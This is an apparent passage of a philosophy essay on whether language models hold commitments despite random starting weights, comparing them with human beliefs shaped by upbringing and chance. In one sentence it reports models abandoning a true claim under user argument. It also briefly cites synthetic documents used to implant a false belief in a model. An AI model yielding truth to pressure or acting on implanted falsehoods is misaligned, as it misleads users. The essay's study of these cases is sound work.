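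Training can also produce effects that it did not select for. When Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, the numbers it wrote changed slightly. Like the thump of a heart, the change was more a by-product than a function, but it was enough to influence another model.

A network could in principle really be like Swampman. Imagine that a program draws random starting weights for a model with 410 million weights and happens to get exactly the weights of a finished, trained model. If each weight takes 16 bits and every pattern is equally likely, the odds against this are about 2 to the power of 6.56 billion to 1, and the first number has nearly two billion digits. This network would affirm that the Earth is round as reliably as the trained one, but on a strict historical theory its states would not be about anything. A downloaded copy of the trained model, however, can inherit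 the original's functions because its weights were copied from the original.

Real language models are either trained networks or copies of them, so historical theories do not support the objection from chance. These theories count against attributing commitments to untrained networks, such as some of those that Heap and colleagues examined, but not to networks that were trained from random starting weights.

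### What training selects language models to represent

A history of selection doesn't settle what a network's states are about. Dretske discussed marine bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them along the Earth's magnetic field, down towards mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This counts as a mistake only if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate magnetic north, they worked correctly.

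A language model learns about the Earth's shape through text, so its state may have the function of tracking the planet's shape, or only of tracking what people write about it. Dretske suggested that an animal can represent a distant thing, rather than nearer signs of it, if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. No fixed list of signs would then cover everything the state responds to. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is eventually complete. For a language model, it would be complete once developers stop changing the weights.

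The answer is easier for grammar, because predicting text rewards a network for tracking whether a subject is singular or plural, and this fact is in the text. Millière and Buckner describe how a researcher could identify a mistake about it. Suppose the subject is singular but the network predicts a plural verb. If a probe reads the network's activity as "plural", and changing only that activity to "singular" corrects the verb, this is evidence that the network had misrepresented the subject. The network's history provides the standard for being wrong, and the intervention shows that the wrong state caused the error.

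According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that predicting text could give a model's states the right function to represent facts about the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière replied in 2025 that later training on human preferences can do so, because it favours states that help to produce factually accurate answers. On their view, a model can represent the world without a camera or a body, and having them wouldn't be enough without the right kind of learning.

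Pretraining and human feedback can reward different answers about whether astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon. If most of the training text says they can, pretraining rewards the model for repeating the claim. Raters who check the facts reward it for saying they can't. But raters who believe the claim would reward the error, and others might reward an answer because it sounds confident. Mollo and Millière's argument is therefore strongest where developers reward accuracy. To know how far it applies to a particular model, someone would have to examine how developers trained that model.

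### The argument that model outputs mean nothing

Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that whatever language models write is meaningless. Words can usually mean more than one thing, and in their view the speaker's intention decides which. In their example, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that, but most people would judge what she said to be false. They conclude that her intention settles what she said, even when another interpretation is more natural. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so nothing settles what the models' words mean.

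They compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell a sentence. Readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they can still learn from the model this way. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model answers with a sentence about bats, they are most likely to learn something by taking "bat" to mean the animal.

These intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and it is enough that the first explains why she spoke. Hattangadi and Schoubye think that language models can't have even implicit intentions of this kind. Models receive text as tokens, and "bat" gets the same numerical code in either sense. All of their training teaches them to predict tokens.

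The point about codes is true only of the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates the code for a word with information from the words before it. The activity for "bat" can therefore differ after a passage about caves and after one about cricket. A researcher could change the cave pattern into the cricket pattern and see whether the model went on to write about innings instead of wings. If it did, something in the model would play much the same role as Sita's concept. Hattangadi and Schoubye could still deny that this state was about bats, but they would need a theory of content to support that.

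Others argue that a model can take over the meanings of words from the people who wrote its training text. Hattangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, so what she says about Peano is false. She still refers to Peano, although her only belief about him is wrong, because she got the name from people who used it for him. A language model also gets its names from people who used them for particular things. This history belongs to the words, so it doesn't depend on the seed. Two networks trained from different seeds on the same text would get the name "Peano" from the same writers.

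Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name also requires an intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke noted that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Millière and Buckner report two answers. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp argues that borrowing a name requires no intention, since people can pass on a name just by repeating it.

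Hattangadi and Schoubye also imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke a language with English grammar but quite different meanings. If the text had the same statistical patterns, the network would learn the same weights and write the same sentences. They conclude that the network doesn't respond to meaning. But someone who thinks that content depends on history would also expect the weights to be the same, just as photographs of identical twins can look exactly alike even though each is of a different twin.

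Whether a model's sentences have meaning and whether the states that produce them represent anything are also separate questions. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* gets its meaning from Carson, although the photocopier doesn't represent anything. Conversely, a network's sentences might have no literal meaning of their own, while the state behind them tracked the shape of the Earth and guided its answers about ships and flight routes. A commitment in the working sense is a state of this kind, so Hattangadi and Schoubye's argument would have to cover the state as well as the sentence.

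## Human beliefs that depend on upbringing and luck

People also hold some of their most carefully argued beliefs because of accidents. G. A. Cohen (2000) describes one of his own in *Paradoxes of Conviction*. In 1961 he could study philosophy at Harvard or Oxford, and he chose Oxford because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true just because of what their words mean, from synthetic truths, which depend on more than that. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic if anything is. In his second year he read an article by Willard Van Orman Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher, who denied that there are any analytic truths. Cohen studied Quine's arguments carefully, decided they were bad and kept the distinction.

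Most philosophers of Cohen's generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction. Cohen couldn't believe this was a coincidence. He concluded that, in some sense, he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him because going to Oxford was an irrelevant influence, meaning a cause of his belief that has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

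Cohen and the philosophers who responded to him ask whether someone should keep a belief that they owe to upbringing or luck, and take for granted that it is a belief. Cohen owed his view about analytic truths to a wish to see Europe, but nobody in this debate suggests that he therefore had no view, or that it played no part in what he said about such truths. The objection from chance depends on that inference, and this literature offers no argument for it.

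### Cohen's argument

Cohen thought the same problem affects beliefs that matter much more to people. He imagines identical twins raised apart, one as a Presbyterian and the other as a Catholic, who meet at twenty. Each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. Then each realises that if they had swapped homes, they would very probably have swapped religions too. Meeting a Jewish triplet would raise the same doubt about the Christianity they share, and meeting an atheist quadruplet would raise it about their belief in God. People without a twin face the same problem, because they can easily imagine one who grew up elsewhere and disagrees.

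His argument has three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than another when you know that you lack good reason to.
2. You lack good reason to if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds are better than those of people who believe the other thing.
3. Many people can easily come to see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better than other people's.

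It follows that these people's beliefs are irrational. Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, but he found the premises hard to fault and the conclusion hard to accept.

The argument does not undermine every belief from childhood. Someone raised to believe that the Earth is round might have believed it was flat if they had grown up among flat-earthers. But that person can reply that the evidence for a round Earth is overwhelming. The twins cannot reply this way if each admits that the other's grounds are just as good.

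Growing up with a view may teach people the best case for it, but that doesn't show that the view is better supported than its rivals. Cohen grew up in a communist home and could often dismiss attacks on Marxism as superficial, but he had no reason to think that people on the other side knew a less sophisticated case for their own view. Giving up religious and political convictions and keeping to technical subjects doesn't solve the problem either, because the Oxford case involves beliefs about the analytic/synthetic distinction, which are about as technical as beliefs can be.

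The political theorist Brian Barry objected that Cohen's standard was too high. Two people may see the same play and agree about its strengths and weaknesses, yet disagree about how good it is because they weigh them differently. Neither seems irrational. Cohen replied that they can comfortably go on disagreeing if each thinks their own judgement is better, but that if both put the difference down to their backgrounds, it is odd for them to persist, as it is for the twins.

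### How much evidence an upbringing provides

Probabilities make the contrast between the twins and the round-earther more precise. Let T mean that a claim is true, and B that someone's upbringing led them to believe it. By Bayes' theorem:

P(T | B) = P(B | T) · P(T) / [P(B | T) · P(T) + P(B | not T) · P(not T)]

Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.5 before we consider the believer's upbringing. If the upbringing had a 0.7 chance of producing the belief whether or not the claim was true, its probability is still 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.35), or 0.5. If that chance was 0.8 when the claim was true and 0.2 when it was false, its probability rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8.

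In *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, Schoenfield (2023) defines regarding a belief as formed arbitrarily as thinking that you were just as likely to form it whether or not it was true. In one of her examples, a coin toss determines whether a wall is red or blue, and a separate toss determines whether it looks red or blue to her.

An arbitrary belief still has an even chance of being true in such a case, so it isn't obvious why she should avoid forming one. Schoenfield sees nothing wrong with an even bet of ten dollars. Her answer depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose that the penalty for a degree of confidence is the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The economist who paid for honest forecasts of rain used the same measure. Staying at 0.5 always costs 0.25. A process that moves her to 0.8 or 0.2 at random,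 regardless of the truth, costs on average:

½ · (0.2)² + ½ · (0.8)² = 0.34

On this measure she should stay at 0.5. If the penalty were simply the distance from the truth, the average penalty would be 0.5 for both options, and she would have no reason to avoid the gamble.

Schoenfield prefers measures on which people always expect their own degree of confidence to do best, partly because we use beliefs to make decisions we can't foresee. If she is only 50% confident that a nearby post office is still open, she may want to walk there on a pleasant afternoon with a wedding present, but not with a job application due the next day. Raising her confidence at random would make her more likely to take the wrong risk.

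By the squared measure, letting an upbringing influence us can also be worthwhile. Suppose her upbringing moves her confidence in the claim to 0.8 four times out of five if the claim is true and once in five if it is false, and otherwise moves it to 0.2. Her average penalty is then 0.16, compared with 0.25 if she stays at 0.5.

Learning that an influence was arbitrary doesn't cancel other evidence. If photographs from orbit justify a probability of 0.95 that the Earth is round, someone who learns that their upbringing would have taught them this whether or not it was true can stay at 0.95. Cohen's case is harder because Oxford may have affected how strong the arguments seemed to him, so he can't easily separate his evidence from the influence.

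### Whether the cause of a belief matters in itself

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a belief whose cause is also a reason for it. He believes that Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. By contrast, going to Oxford was a cause of Cohen's belief but is not a reason for it. White argues that, general scepticism aside, learning of such a cause does not by itself give someone a reason to doubt the belief. If Cohen should be troubled, it is because intelligent, well-informed philosophers disagree with him, and their disagreement would matter even if he knew nothing about the origin of his view.

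White considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any graduate students there would reject the distinction. White says that Cohen should still worry, but that his worry is still about disagreement.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) replies that people can have reason to doubt a belief that nobody disputes. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole country, perhaps nobody there would disagree, but anyone who discovered the brainwashing would have reason to doubt what they had been taught. She treats disagreement and irrelevant influences as two sources of evidence that someone has made an error. When two people disagree about a sum, one of them has probably just miscalculated. An irrelevant influence more often points to a systematic fault, such as a bias.

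Others think that irrelevant influences don't matter at all. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that someone with good reasons for a belief could count it as luck that their upbringing inclined them towards it. Vavova answers with the example of someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. They should then doubt the belief, just as they should if an old atlas gave the capital as Augusta, even though facts about hypnosis are not facts about Maine.

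These examples show that the cause of a belief can matter even when nobody disagrees with it. They don't show that the cause adds much to the disagreement in Cohen's case, since he discovered Oxford's influence by noticing that people from Harvard disagreed with him.

### Being lucky enough to reason well

How worried Cohen should be may depend on how Oxford influenced him. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, compares two possibilities. In the first, Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards for judging arguments, but students at both are too easily impressed by their own professors. Cohen should then become less confident, because he has probably violated his own standards. Elga compares him to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk from lack of oxygen. Lack of oxygen can impair her reasoning while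 making her feel relaxed and confident, so she should doubt her calculation even if she did it perfectly.

In the other possibility, each university teaches different standards and its students apply them correctly. Elga argues that learning this gives Cohen no new reason for doubt. Cohen may still find it unsettling, because at most one of the two opposing views can be justified and he has no independent reason to think that he was the lucky one. But this worry depends on assuming that someone without an independent reason has no good reason at all. The same assumption would cast doubt on any coherent set of beliefs, since some coherent sets are unjustified. Elga thinks the thought about Harvard only reminds Cohen of this general sceptical problem, and that any solution to it would also solve his.

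Elga uses the example of twins, Jack and Jill, to argue that someone can reasonably stand by a view that depended on chance. The twins grew up together with the same evidence about God. When they were babies, their parents gave Jill a treatment that made arguments for God seem more persuasive and Jack one that made them seem less persuasive. A coin toss decided which twin got which. Suppose Jill sees a video of the toss and demonstrations of the treatments' effects. She may change her mind about some arguments, but she will end up with some considered opinion about God, and she should accept that it partly depends on the toss. If it were never reasonable to hold such an opinion, no reasonable person could ever learn that they were in Jill's position, which Elga finds absurd.

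Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, replies that learning of an irrelevant influence may give a person reason, by their own standards, to lose confidence. We generally prefer theories that explain striking facts to theories that treat them as accidents. People's reliability about a whole subject, such as mathematics, is a striking fact. If someone discovers that they could be reliable only by accident, one natural response is to doubt that they are reliable.

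Schechter imagines that God has given him one of many coherent sets of standards, only one of which is correct. God might have given him the correct set out of kindness, or might have picked a set by tossing coins. In both cases he knows about the alternatives and has no independent reason to think that his standards are correct, but the second case is much more disturbing. Elga's account can't explain this, because it traces the disturbance to a sceptical problem that is the same in both. Schechter thinks the cases differ because only the first explains why his standards would be right.

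This seems a serious problem for Elga, and it fits the calculation from Bayes' theorem. A kind God would be more likely to give someone correct standards than incorrect ones. If God instead picked at random from ten possible sets of standards, the chance of getting the right one would be 10%. Schechter allows a possible exception for our most basic rules of reasoning, because it may be impossible to follow rules that tell us not to trust them.

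### Having good reason to think you are mistaken

Vavova tries to take irrelevant influences seriously without making everyone a sceptic. Under the proposed rule, if you have good reason to think you are mistaken about something, and that reason is independent of both your belief and the arguments for it, you should adjust your confidence accordingly, as far as you can.

She illustrates the rule with an experiment in which participants watch a video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients. One participant finds the data so convincing that she buys her grandmother a dog. The experimenters then tell her that half of the participants saw hidden images in the video that biased them towards believing that pets help. The participant can't dismiss the problem by reasoning that pets do help, so she was lucky enough to be in the other group. The experimenters, however, can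 ignore the mere possibility that they were biased in the same way, because nothing suggests it happened.

Vavova contrasts her rule with a stricter one, under which people must lose confidence unless they have independent reason to think that they are *not* mistaken. Hardly any belief would pass that test, since nobody can show independently of all their experience that they aren't a brain in a vat. Some language models gave up the claim that the Earth is round when users argued that the models' confidence came only from training, and that argument seems to rely on the stricter rule.

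Under Vavova's rule, whether Cohen should lose confidence depends on what else he knows. Suppose that Oxford and Harvard had each hired one of two chefs, and one of them was secretly putting a drug in the food that causes false beliefs. If Cohen didn't know which university had hired that chef, he should lose confidence. His real situation is also worrying. He thought that the universities were equally good at teaching philosophy, yet their students came to opposite conclusions about the distinction. If there is a fact of the matter, one group must be wrong, and he has no independent reason to think it is Harvard's. He can't argue that Oxford must be better because it taught him the truth about the distinction. But if Quine had been dazzling and his Oxford counterpart, A. J. Ayer, dull, Cohen could reasonably suspect that Harvard's students had been more easily swayed.

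Some influences are too weak to justify giving up a belief but strong enough to justify checking it. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi 2023) describes Jane, who has read in old library documents that Catherine the Great sang Homer's poems in the bath. She then hears that forgers have replaced documents in one of the city's 800 libraries. If every library is equally likely, the chance that it is hers is 0.125%. That is too small to justify abandoning her belief, but it gives her good reason to phone the library. If she then learns that more than 90% of the library's historical documents were forgeries, she has much more reason to doubt what she read.

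### When the evidence permits more than one belief

Perhaps neither Cohen nor his Harvard contemporaries were irrational. According to permissivism, the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) cites Gideon Rosen's example of palaeontologists who study the same evidence and disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. She adds that it is hard to believe there is an exact number of black ravens, such as 28, that someone must see before they can rationally believe that all ravens are black.

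White had challenged this view in 2005. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. The juror could study the evidence for a week or take one of two pills at random, one causing belief in guilt and the other belief in innocence. Either belief would be rational, so taking a pill seems as likely to lead the juror to the truth as studying the evidence. Since that seems absurd, White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

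Schoenfield argues that when the evidence permits either belief, learning about an irrelevant influence needn't make a person much less confident. On the version of permissivism she defends, what a person should believe depends partly on their epistemic standards, roughly their way of getting from evidence to belief, and people use standards that they expect to lead to the truth. A juror who expects her standards to give the right verdict in 80% of such trials has good reason not to take a pill that would give her the right belief only half the time.

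The difficulty is that another juror may be just as confident in different standards. If the two always reached opposite verdicts, they couldn't both be right 80% of the time, because whenever one was right the other would be wrong. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to prefer either juror. Schoenfield's answer therefore works from the juror's own point of view, but it doesn't show that this point of view is reliable. (Other philosophers think that a choice can settle a case where reasons run out, which is a different answer to arbitrariness.)

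Vavova also points out that permissivism allows for ordinary mistakes. Even if two sets of standards are both rational, a juror may fail to follow her own. Vavova reports that Schoenfield herself thinks Cohen may have made this mistake by judging the arguments in a way that conflicted with his other beliefs and standards.

### Indoctrination

When people say "you only believe that because of how you grew up", they sometimes mean that you were indoctrinated, not just that you hold the belief by accident. In *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson (2016) imagine Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s who preaches against women's suffrage. An aunt with radical views had once interested him in a feminist book, but his seminary teachers rebuked him for it, and his community later encouraged him to oppose suffrage. The aunt now tells him that he opposes it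 only because he grew up thinking of patriarchy as natural. She is objecting that the people around him used methods designed to make him accept what he would otherwise have rejected.

DiPaolo and Simpson argue that it would do little good just to remind Ernest that others disagree, or to ask whether he has met his own standards. He probably thinks he has already considered both points, and his training may have taught him to underrate his opponents. Asking how his teachers responded to dissent would draw his attention to something he may have overlooked.

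They describe indoctrination as anti-reliable, meaning that it is more likely to instil a claim if the claim is false. If it instils a claim with a probability of 0.4 when the claim is true and 0.6 when it is false, someone who gave the claim a probability of 0.5 should lower it to 0.4 on learning that they were indoctrinated to believe it. Indoctrination may typically be anti-reliable where teachers punish doubt because their claims wouldn't survive open discussion. But a school that punished doubts about the multiplication table would be using similar methods to teach something true, so the reliability of indoctrination also depends on what people are indoctrinated to believe, and why.

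### What produced a belief and what now keeps it in place

A belief formed without evidence can later rest on good evidence. For example, a landlord who dislikes foreigners hears a new tenant's accent and decides, with no evidence, that she isn't paying her rent. Two months later he checks his bank statements and finds that no payments have arrived. Prejudice produced his belief, but the statements may now be its sustaining ground, the reason he still holds it.

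One way to find out is to ask what would change his mind. Suppose the bank discovers it put her payments into the wrong account. If he then accepts that she has paid, the statements were sustaining his belief. If he accuses her of tricking the bank, his prejudice was at least partly responsible. Before the discovery, either the prejudice or the statements might also have been enough to sustain the belief without the other.

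Cohen makes the same distinction about himself. He can easily accept that he came to believe in analytic truths because he studied at Oxford, but he has to think he holds the belief now for good reasons. This doesn't remove the problem for him, because Oxford may still affect which reasons he finds good. The landlord's prejudice may explain why he checked this tenant's payments so eagerly, but it can't change the figures on a bank statement. Philosophical arguments are harder to check against evidence of that kind. Yarandi notes that an irrelevant factor can influence how a belief persists as well as how it began.

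Training can also give a state a new basis for persisting, as when a weight starts at a useful value by luck and training then keeps it there.

### Upbringing, training text and random seeds

A person's upbringing is more like a network's training text than its random seed. Parents and teachers pass on claims that other people have checked, so an upbringing can make someone more likely to believe a claim if it is true. Training text can do the same for a network, but a seed can't, because it has no connection with the facts.

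Suppose developers train many networks on the same text with different random seeds, then ask them a yes-or-no question whose answer is not obvious. If half say yes and half say no, and the split would have been the same whichever answer was true, one network's answer carries no information, and anyone who started at a probability of 0.5 should stay there. But suppose the text leads all the networks to the same answer, and that this answer would be yes with probability 0.8 if yes was true and 0.2 if it was false. Then a yes from one network raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, whatever its seed. Asking the others adds nothing, because they would also say yes.

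An even split would be a reason to distrust the answer, and perhaps to change the network, but not to conclude that the network has no commitment.

Cohen's choice of university resembles a coin toss that decides which pages go into a training text, because his choice determined who taught him. Elga's twins, Jack and Jill, are closer to networks with different seeds, because they had the same evidence and chance affected how they weighed it. Similarly, the 100 BERT copies learned from the same examples but came to judge sentences differently. By Vavova's standard, the failures of some copies give users an independent reason to doubt how an untested copy will judge sentences with the subject and object swapped.

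Indoctrination is also more like choosing a model's training text than choosing its random seed. The closest example is the synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant a false claim in a model. Anyone who knew how the documents were made would have reason to doubt the claim, however firmly the model held it.

### Chance in the wiring of a fly's brain

The nearest biological parallel to random starting weights is chance in brain development. In 2020, Linneweber and colleagues studied this in fruit flies, looking at a group of nerve cells that link the two sides of the visual system. *What makes each of us unique?*, a review of research on individuality, explains that a random process determines which of two areas each cell connects to. The flies had between 22 and 68 of these cells, and the connections on the left often differed from those on the right.

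The researchers let each fly walk between two dark stripes that it could see but not reach. Some flies walked back and forth fairly straight, and others wandered widely. Each fly behaved in much the same way on different days, but even flies with nearly identical genes differed. The researchers also bred the straightest walkers with each other and did the same with the flies that strayed most. The two groups of offspring varied equally, so the differences did not seem to be inherited.

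Flies whose wiring differed more between left and right tended to walk straighter. This relationship disappeared when the researchers silenced the cells, and the flies kept to their course better when the researchers made the wiring more uneven. These results are evidence that the wiring, which arose by chance, affected how the flies walked. The fly's wiring is therefore more like the toy network's unit z than its idle unit h.

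Biologists don't always know where such chance differences come from. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* describes genetically identical flies that preferred different smells despite growing up in standard conditions. The cause could be anything from the random motion of molecules to the exact amount of food in the container. A developing brain can also reduce the effects of such disturbances, much as training can correct for some differences between starting weights.

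TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different*, a summary of the fly study for general readers, calls it plausible that some human individuality arises from chance wiring, because human brains develop through the same cellular mechanisms as fly brains. It suggests that differences between identical twins who grow up together might illustrate this, but those twins also have different friends, illnesses and accidents. The study doesn't establish that chance wiring gives people different beliefs. A fly's tendency to walk straight is also not a commitment in the working sense, because nobody showed that a fly could revise it for reasons.

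### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People keep learning after chance has influenced their beliefs. Cohen could reread Quine decades later, talk to people from Harvard and form new habits of judging arguments. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so whatever the random seed contributed remains until developers train the model again. This difference doesn't affect whether the model relies on a commitment in the meantime.

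People can also reflect on where their beliefs came from. Cohen noticed a pattern among his colleagues, wondered whether it explained his own view, and considered whether he should give that view up. A language model can write a similar reflection, but researchers would have to test whether writing it changed the state behind the model's answers.

Reflection doesn't always free people from an influence, though. The beliefs that worried Cohen had already survived reflection, and Jill's treatment affected even her most considered judgements. People also have many beliefs that they never examine, such as where the nearest post office is. If people had to examine the origin of a belief to have it, most would have very few beliefs.

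The role of chance is in one respect easier to study in networks than in people, because developers can train a network again with another seed and compare the results. Cohen could only guess what he would have believed if he had gone to Harvard.

The human cases show that a state with an accidental origin can be a belief, because Cohen's was one. They don't show that any network has beliefs, since people and networks might differ in something else that belief requires. If a commitment requires lifelong learning or reflection on one's own reasons, as a sceptic might think, then a network with fixed weights might lack commitments, but it would lack them even if engineers had chosen every weight.

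## Commitments that begin without a reason

Someone could accept that Cohen's view about analytic truths was a belief, whatever caused it, and still think that a commitment requires more than a belief does. In stricter senses, a commitment is a resolve, a certainty that people take for granted when they inquire, a responsibility towards other people, or a value that is really one's own. People sometimes acquire each of these by accident, and the accidental origin matters more for some kinds of commitment than for others.

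### Picking a route and sticking to it

A traveller has to get from Edinburgh to London by train. She can go through York or Carlisle, and the fares, journey times and views suit her equally well. She tosses a coin and it comes up York. She then buys a ticket, books a night in a York hotel and arranges to have dinner there with a friend.

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing an option because one prefers it from picking. People pick when they can't have both options, prefer neither, and would rather have either than go without. A shopper who takes one of twenty identical cans of soup has a reason to take a can, but no reason to take that one. The traveller avoids picking a route directly by flipping the coin, but she first has to pick which route heads will stand for.

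Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans. After the toss, the traveller intends to go through York, so she has new questions to settle, such as where to sleep, and she turns down lunch in Carlisle that day because it no longer fits. She also stops comparing the routes unless something new comes up. A friend's teasing about letting a coin decide gives her no reason to change her mind, but a flood on the line would. Her plan therefore meets the working definition of a commitment.

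Suppose instead she decided that a coin toss was no basis for a plan and tossed again every morning for ten days. The chance of getting York every time is 1 in 1,024, and on average five of the ten tosses would come up Carlisle. She couldn't sensibly book anything, and no later toss would be a better basis for a plan than the first.

Settling on York doesn't make it the better route, though. Bratman denies that forming an intention creates a new reason to act on it, because people could then give themselves a reason to do something foolish just by intending it. If the traveller switched to Carlisle before booking anything, she would lose nothing. But if she valued both routes equally and cancelling her booking would cost £60, she should switch only if she learns something that makes Carlisle more than £60 better.

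Something similar happened in the toy network with the reversed signs, where training fitted the outgoing weight to a sign that arose by chance. The network didn't decide anything, because it never considered two options. A language model that books trips would come closer if it chose randomly between equally good routes, wrote "via York" in its working, and then looked for hotels in York and refused appointments in Carlisle. That note would do much of what Bratman thinks an intention does, for as long as the system kept it and the model went on using it.

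### Commitment as an act of will

In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) argues that some commitments create reasons. You may enjoy talking to Harry, who makes your coffee every morning, without having any special reason to give him a kidney. If you later commit yourself to him as your partner, you may well have such a reason. Unlike a promise, this kind of commitment doesn't require the other person to be aware of it. You can resolve that Harry is the one for you before he knows.

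It is hard to say what such a commitment consists of. It can't just be a belief that Harry is especially valuable, because other people could see the same evidence and share the belief without being committed to him. Chang thinks Bratman's idea of a policy of treating certain considerations as reasons when deliberating comes closer. But if Harry's need for a kidney isn't a reason for you to give him one of yours, the policy amounts to pretending that it is, and if it already is a reason, the policy doesn't explain why.

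Her own answer is that you make his interests reasons for you by willing them to be, much as you might give a new word its meaning by stipulating it. She invents the word "glig" for philosophy papers that are clear, interesting and insightful, and her stipulation gives it that meaning. There are limits to what someone can will to be a reason. In normal circumstances, no one can make wearing red shoes count in favour of giving up an organ by willing it.

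On this account, a state that began arbitrarily can still be a commitment. Chang holds that it can be perfectly rational either to commit to Harry or not to, and that people can commit themselves without consciously deciding to. Meeting him only because you missed a bus doesn't count against your commitment, but it doesn't commit you to him either. Similarly, someone from a long line of lawyers may drift into law without ever being committed to it.

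*Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* also distinguishes resolve from judgement. If a commitment of the will were just endorsing a principle, it would be hard to explain how people act against principles they endorse, as a smoker does when she lights another cigarette while sincerely agreeing that she ought to quit.

One worry about Chang's account is that if people can make a commitment at will, they can also unmake it at will. She accepts this, but replies that you may still owe Harry something if you leave, because he will have come to rely on you. *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2019) raises the related objection that an act of will cannot by itself explain the normative significance of commitments. It proposes instead that people who commit themselves hold themselves accountable, and so come under an obligation to themselves. Chang's later work *Do We Have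 Normative Powers?* considers whether social practices, general principles, human interests or values could explain how willing creates reasons, and finds these explanations inadequate.

A network would need something like a will to have commitments of this kind. The experiments on Othello and on implanted facts don't show that any network has one, since they test only whether a state guides output. But a network without a will would lack these commitments whether its starting weights were random or designed.

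### Choosing standards of evidence

Callahan's *Epistemic Existentialism* (2019) uses this idea to defend permissivism. If our epistemic standards are simply features of our psychology, relying on our own seems arbitrary, as White's example of the juror and the pills suggests. Callahan draws on Chang to argue that our standards, and what it is rational for us to believe, depend partly on our choices and active commitments. The same person could therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence at different times.

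The obvious objection is that this allows people to believe whatever they like. I can decide to go through York, but I can't decide to believe that York is in Wales, and it would be worse if I could. A simple rule for learning from experience shows how far a choice of standards could go. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied a family of such rules. If all n ravens that someone has seen are black, and the only question is whether the next one is black or not, the rules give:

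P(next raven is black) = (n + k/2) / (n + k)

The number k sets how slowly the person generalises. After eight black ravens, someone with k = 2 has a confidence of 0.9 that the next will be black, and someone with k = 12 has a confidence of 0.7. After 88 black ravens, the figures are about 0.99 and 0.94. The choice of k therefore matters when there is little evidence and matters much less when there is a lot. With any positive k, the person still expects the next raven to be black rather than white.

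The objection still has some force. Someone who has already seen the eight ravens and would like to be surer could switch from k = 12 to k = 2. A commitment to a standard would rule this out only if it also applied to unwelcome conclusions, such as the conclusion that a train will be late again after being late eight times in a row. A person who uses one value for good news and another for bad news is choosing conclusions. If rational belief can change with a person's commitments, as Callahan holds, it is important to say when such a change is legitimate.

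Graham Curtiss-Rowlands sets two tests for theories of this kind, according to the Washington University in St Louis notice *Graham Curtiss-Rowlands' paper to appear in Synthese*. A theory should explain how we can regard other people's standards as no less likely than our own to lead to accurate beliefs overall, and why we should still keep our own. He rejects Callahan's account.

The account is also of little use for a network whose standards came from a random seed. The BERT copies judged sentences in different ways, but none of them chose to judge by grammar or by shared words, so a defence that depends on the believer's choice doesn't apply to them.

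### Certainties that nobody argued for

Many of our firmest certainties come from neither a choice nor an argument. Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed them in notes from the end of his life, published posthumously as *On Certainty*. The philosopher G. E. Moore had claimed to know that he had hands and that the Earth had existed for many years. Wittgenstein thought such certainties were too basic to be knowledge. They have to stay in place for us to question or test other things, as hinges must for a door to turn. A geologist who dates a rock, for example, takes it for granted that the Earth has existed for many years.

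Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, explain that people don't reason their way to these certainties. Some are instinctive, and others come from training or repeated exposure. In Wittgenstein's words, "The child learns by believing the adult." Moyal-Sharrock writes that hinges all work as rules "whatever their origin". She calls the certainty that the Earth is round a local hinge because it belongs to the world picture of a particular community at a particular time. In Wittgenstein's day, another local hinge was that nobody had ever been on the Moon.

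Pritchard thinks that particular hinges express a single, more general certainty that our picture of the world as a whole isn't badly mistaken. He calls this the *über* hinge commitment. A child needs it before they can ask for reasons. The certainty that one has hands is a hinge because doubting it in ordinary circumstances would call nearly everything else into doubt too. A patient who wakes up in hospital after an explosion might sensibly wonder whether they still have hands, and look. The certainty then becomes an ordinary belief that rests on evidence.

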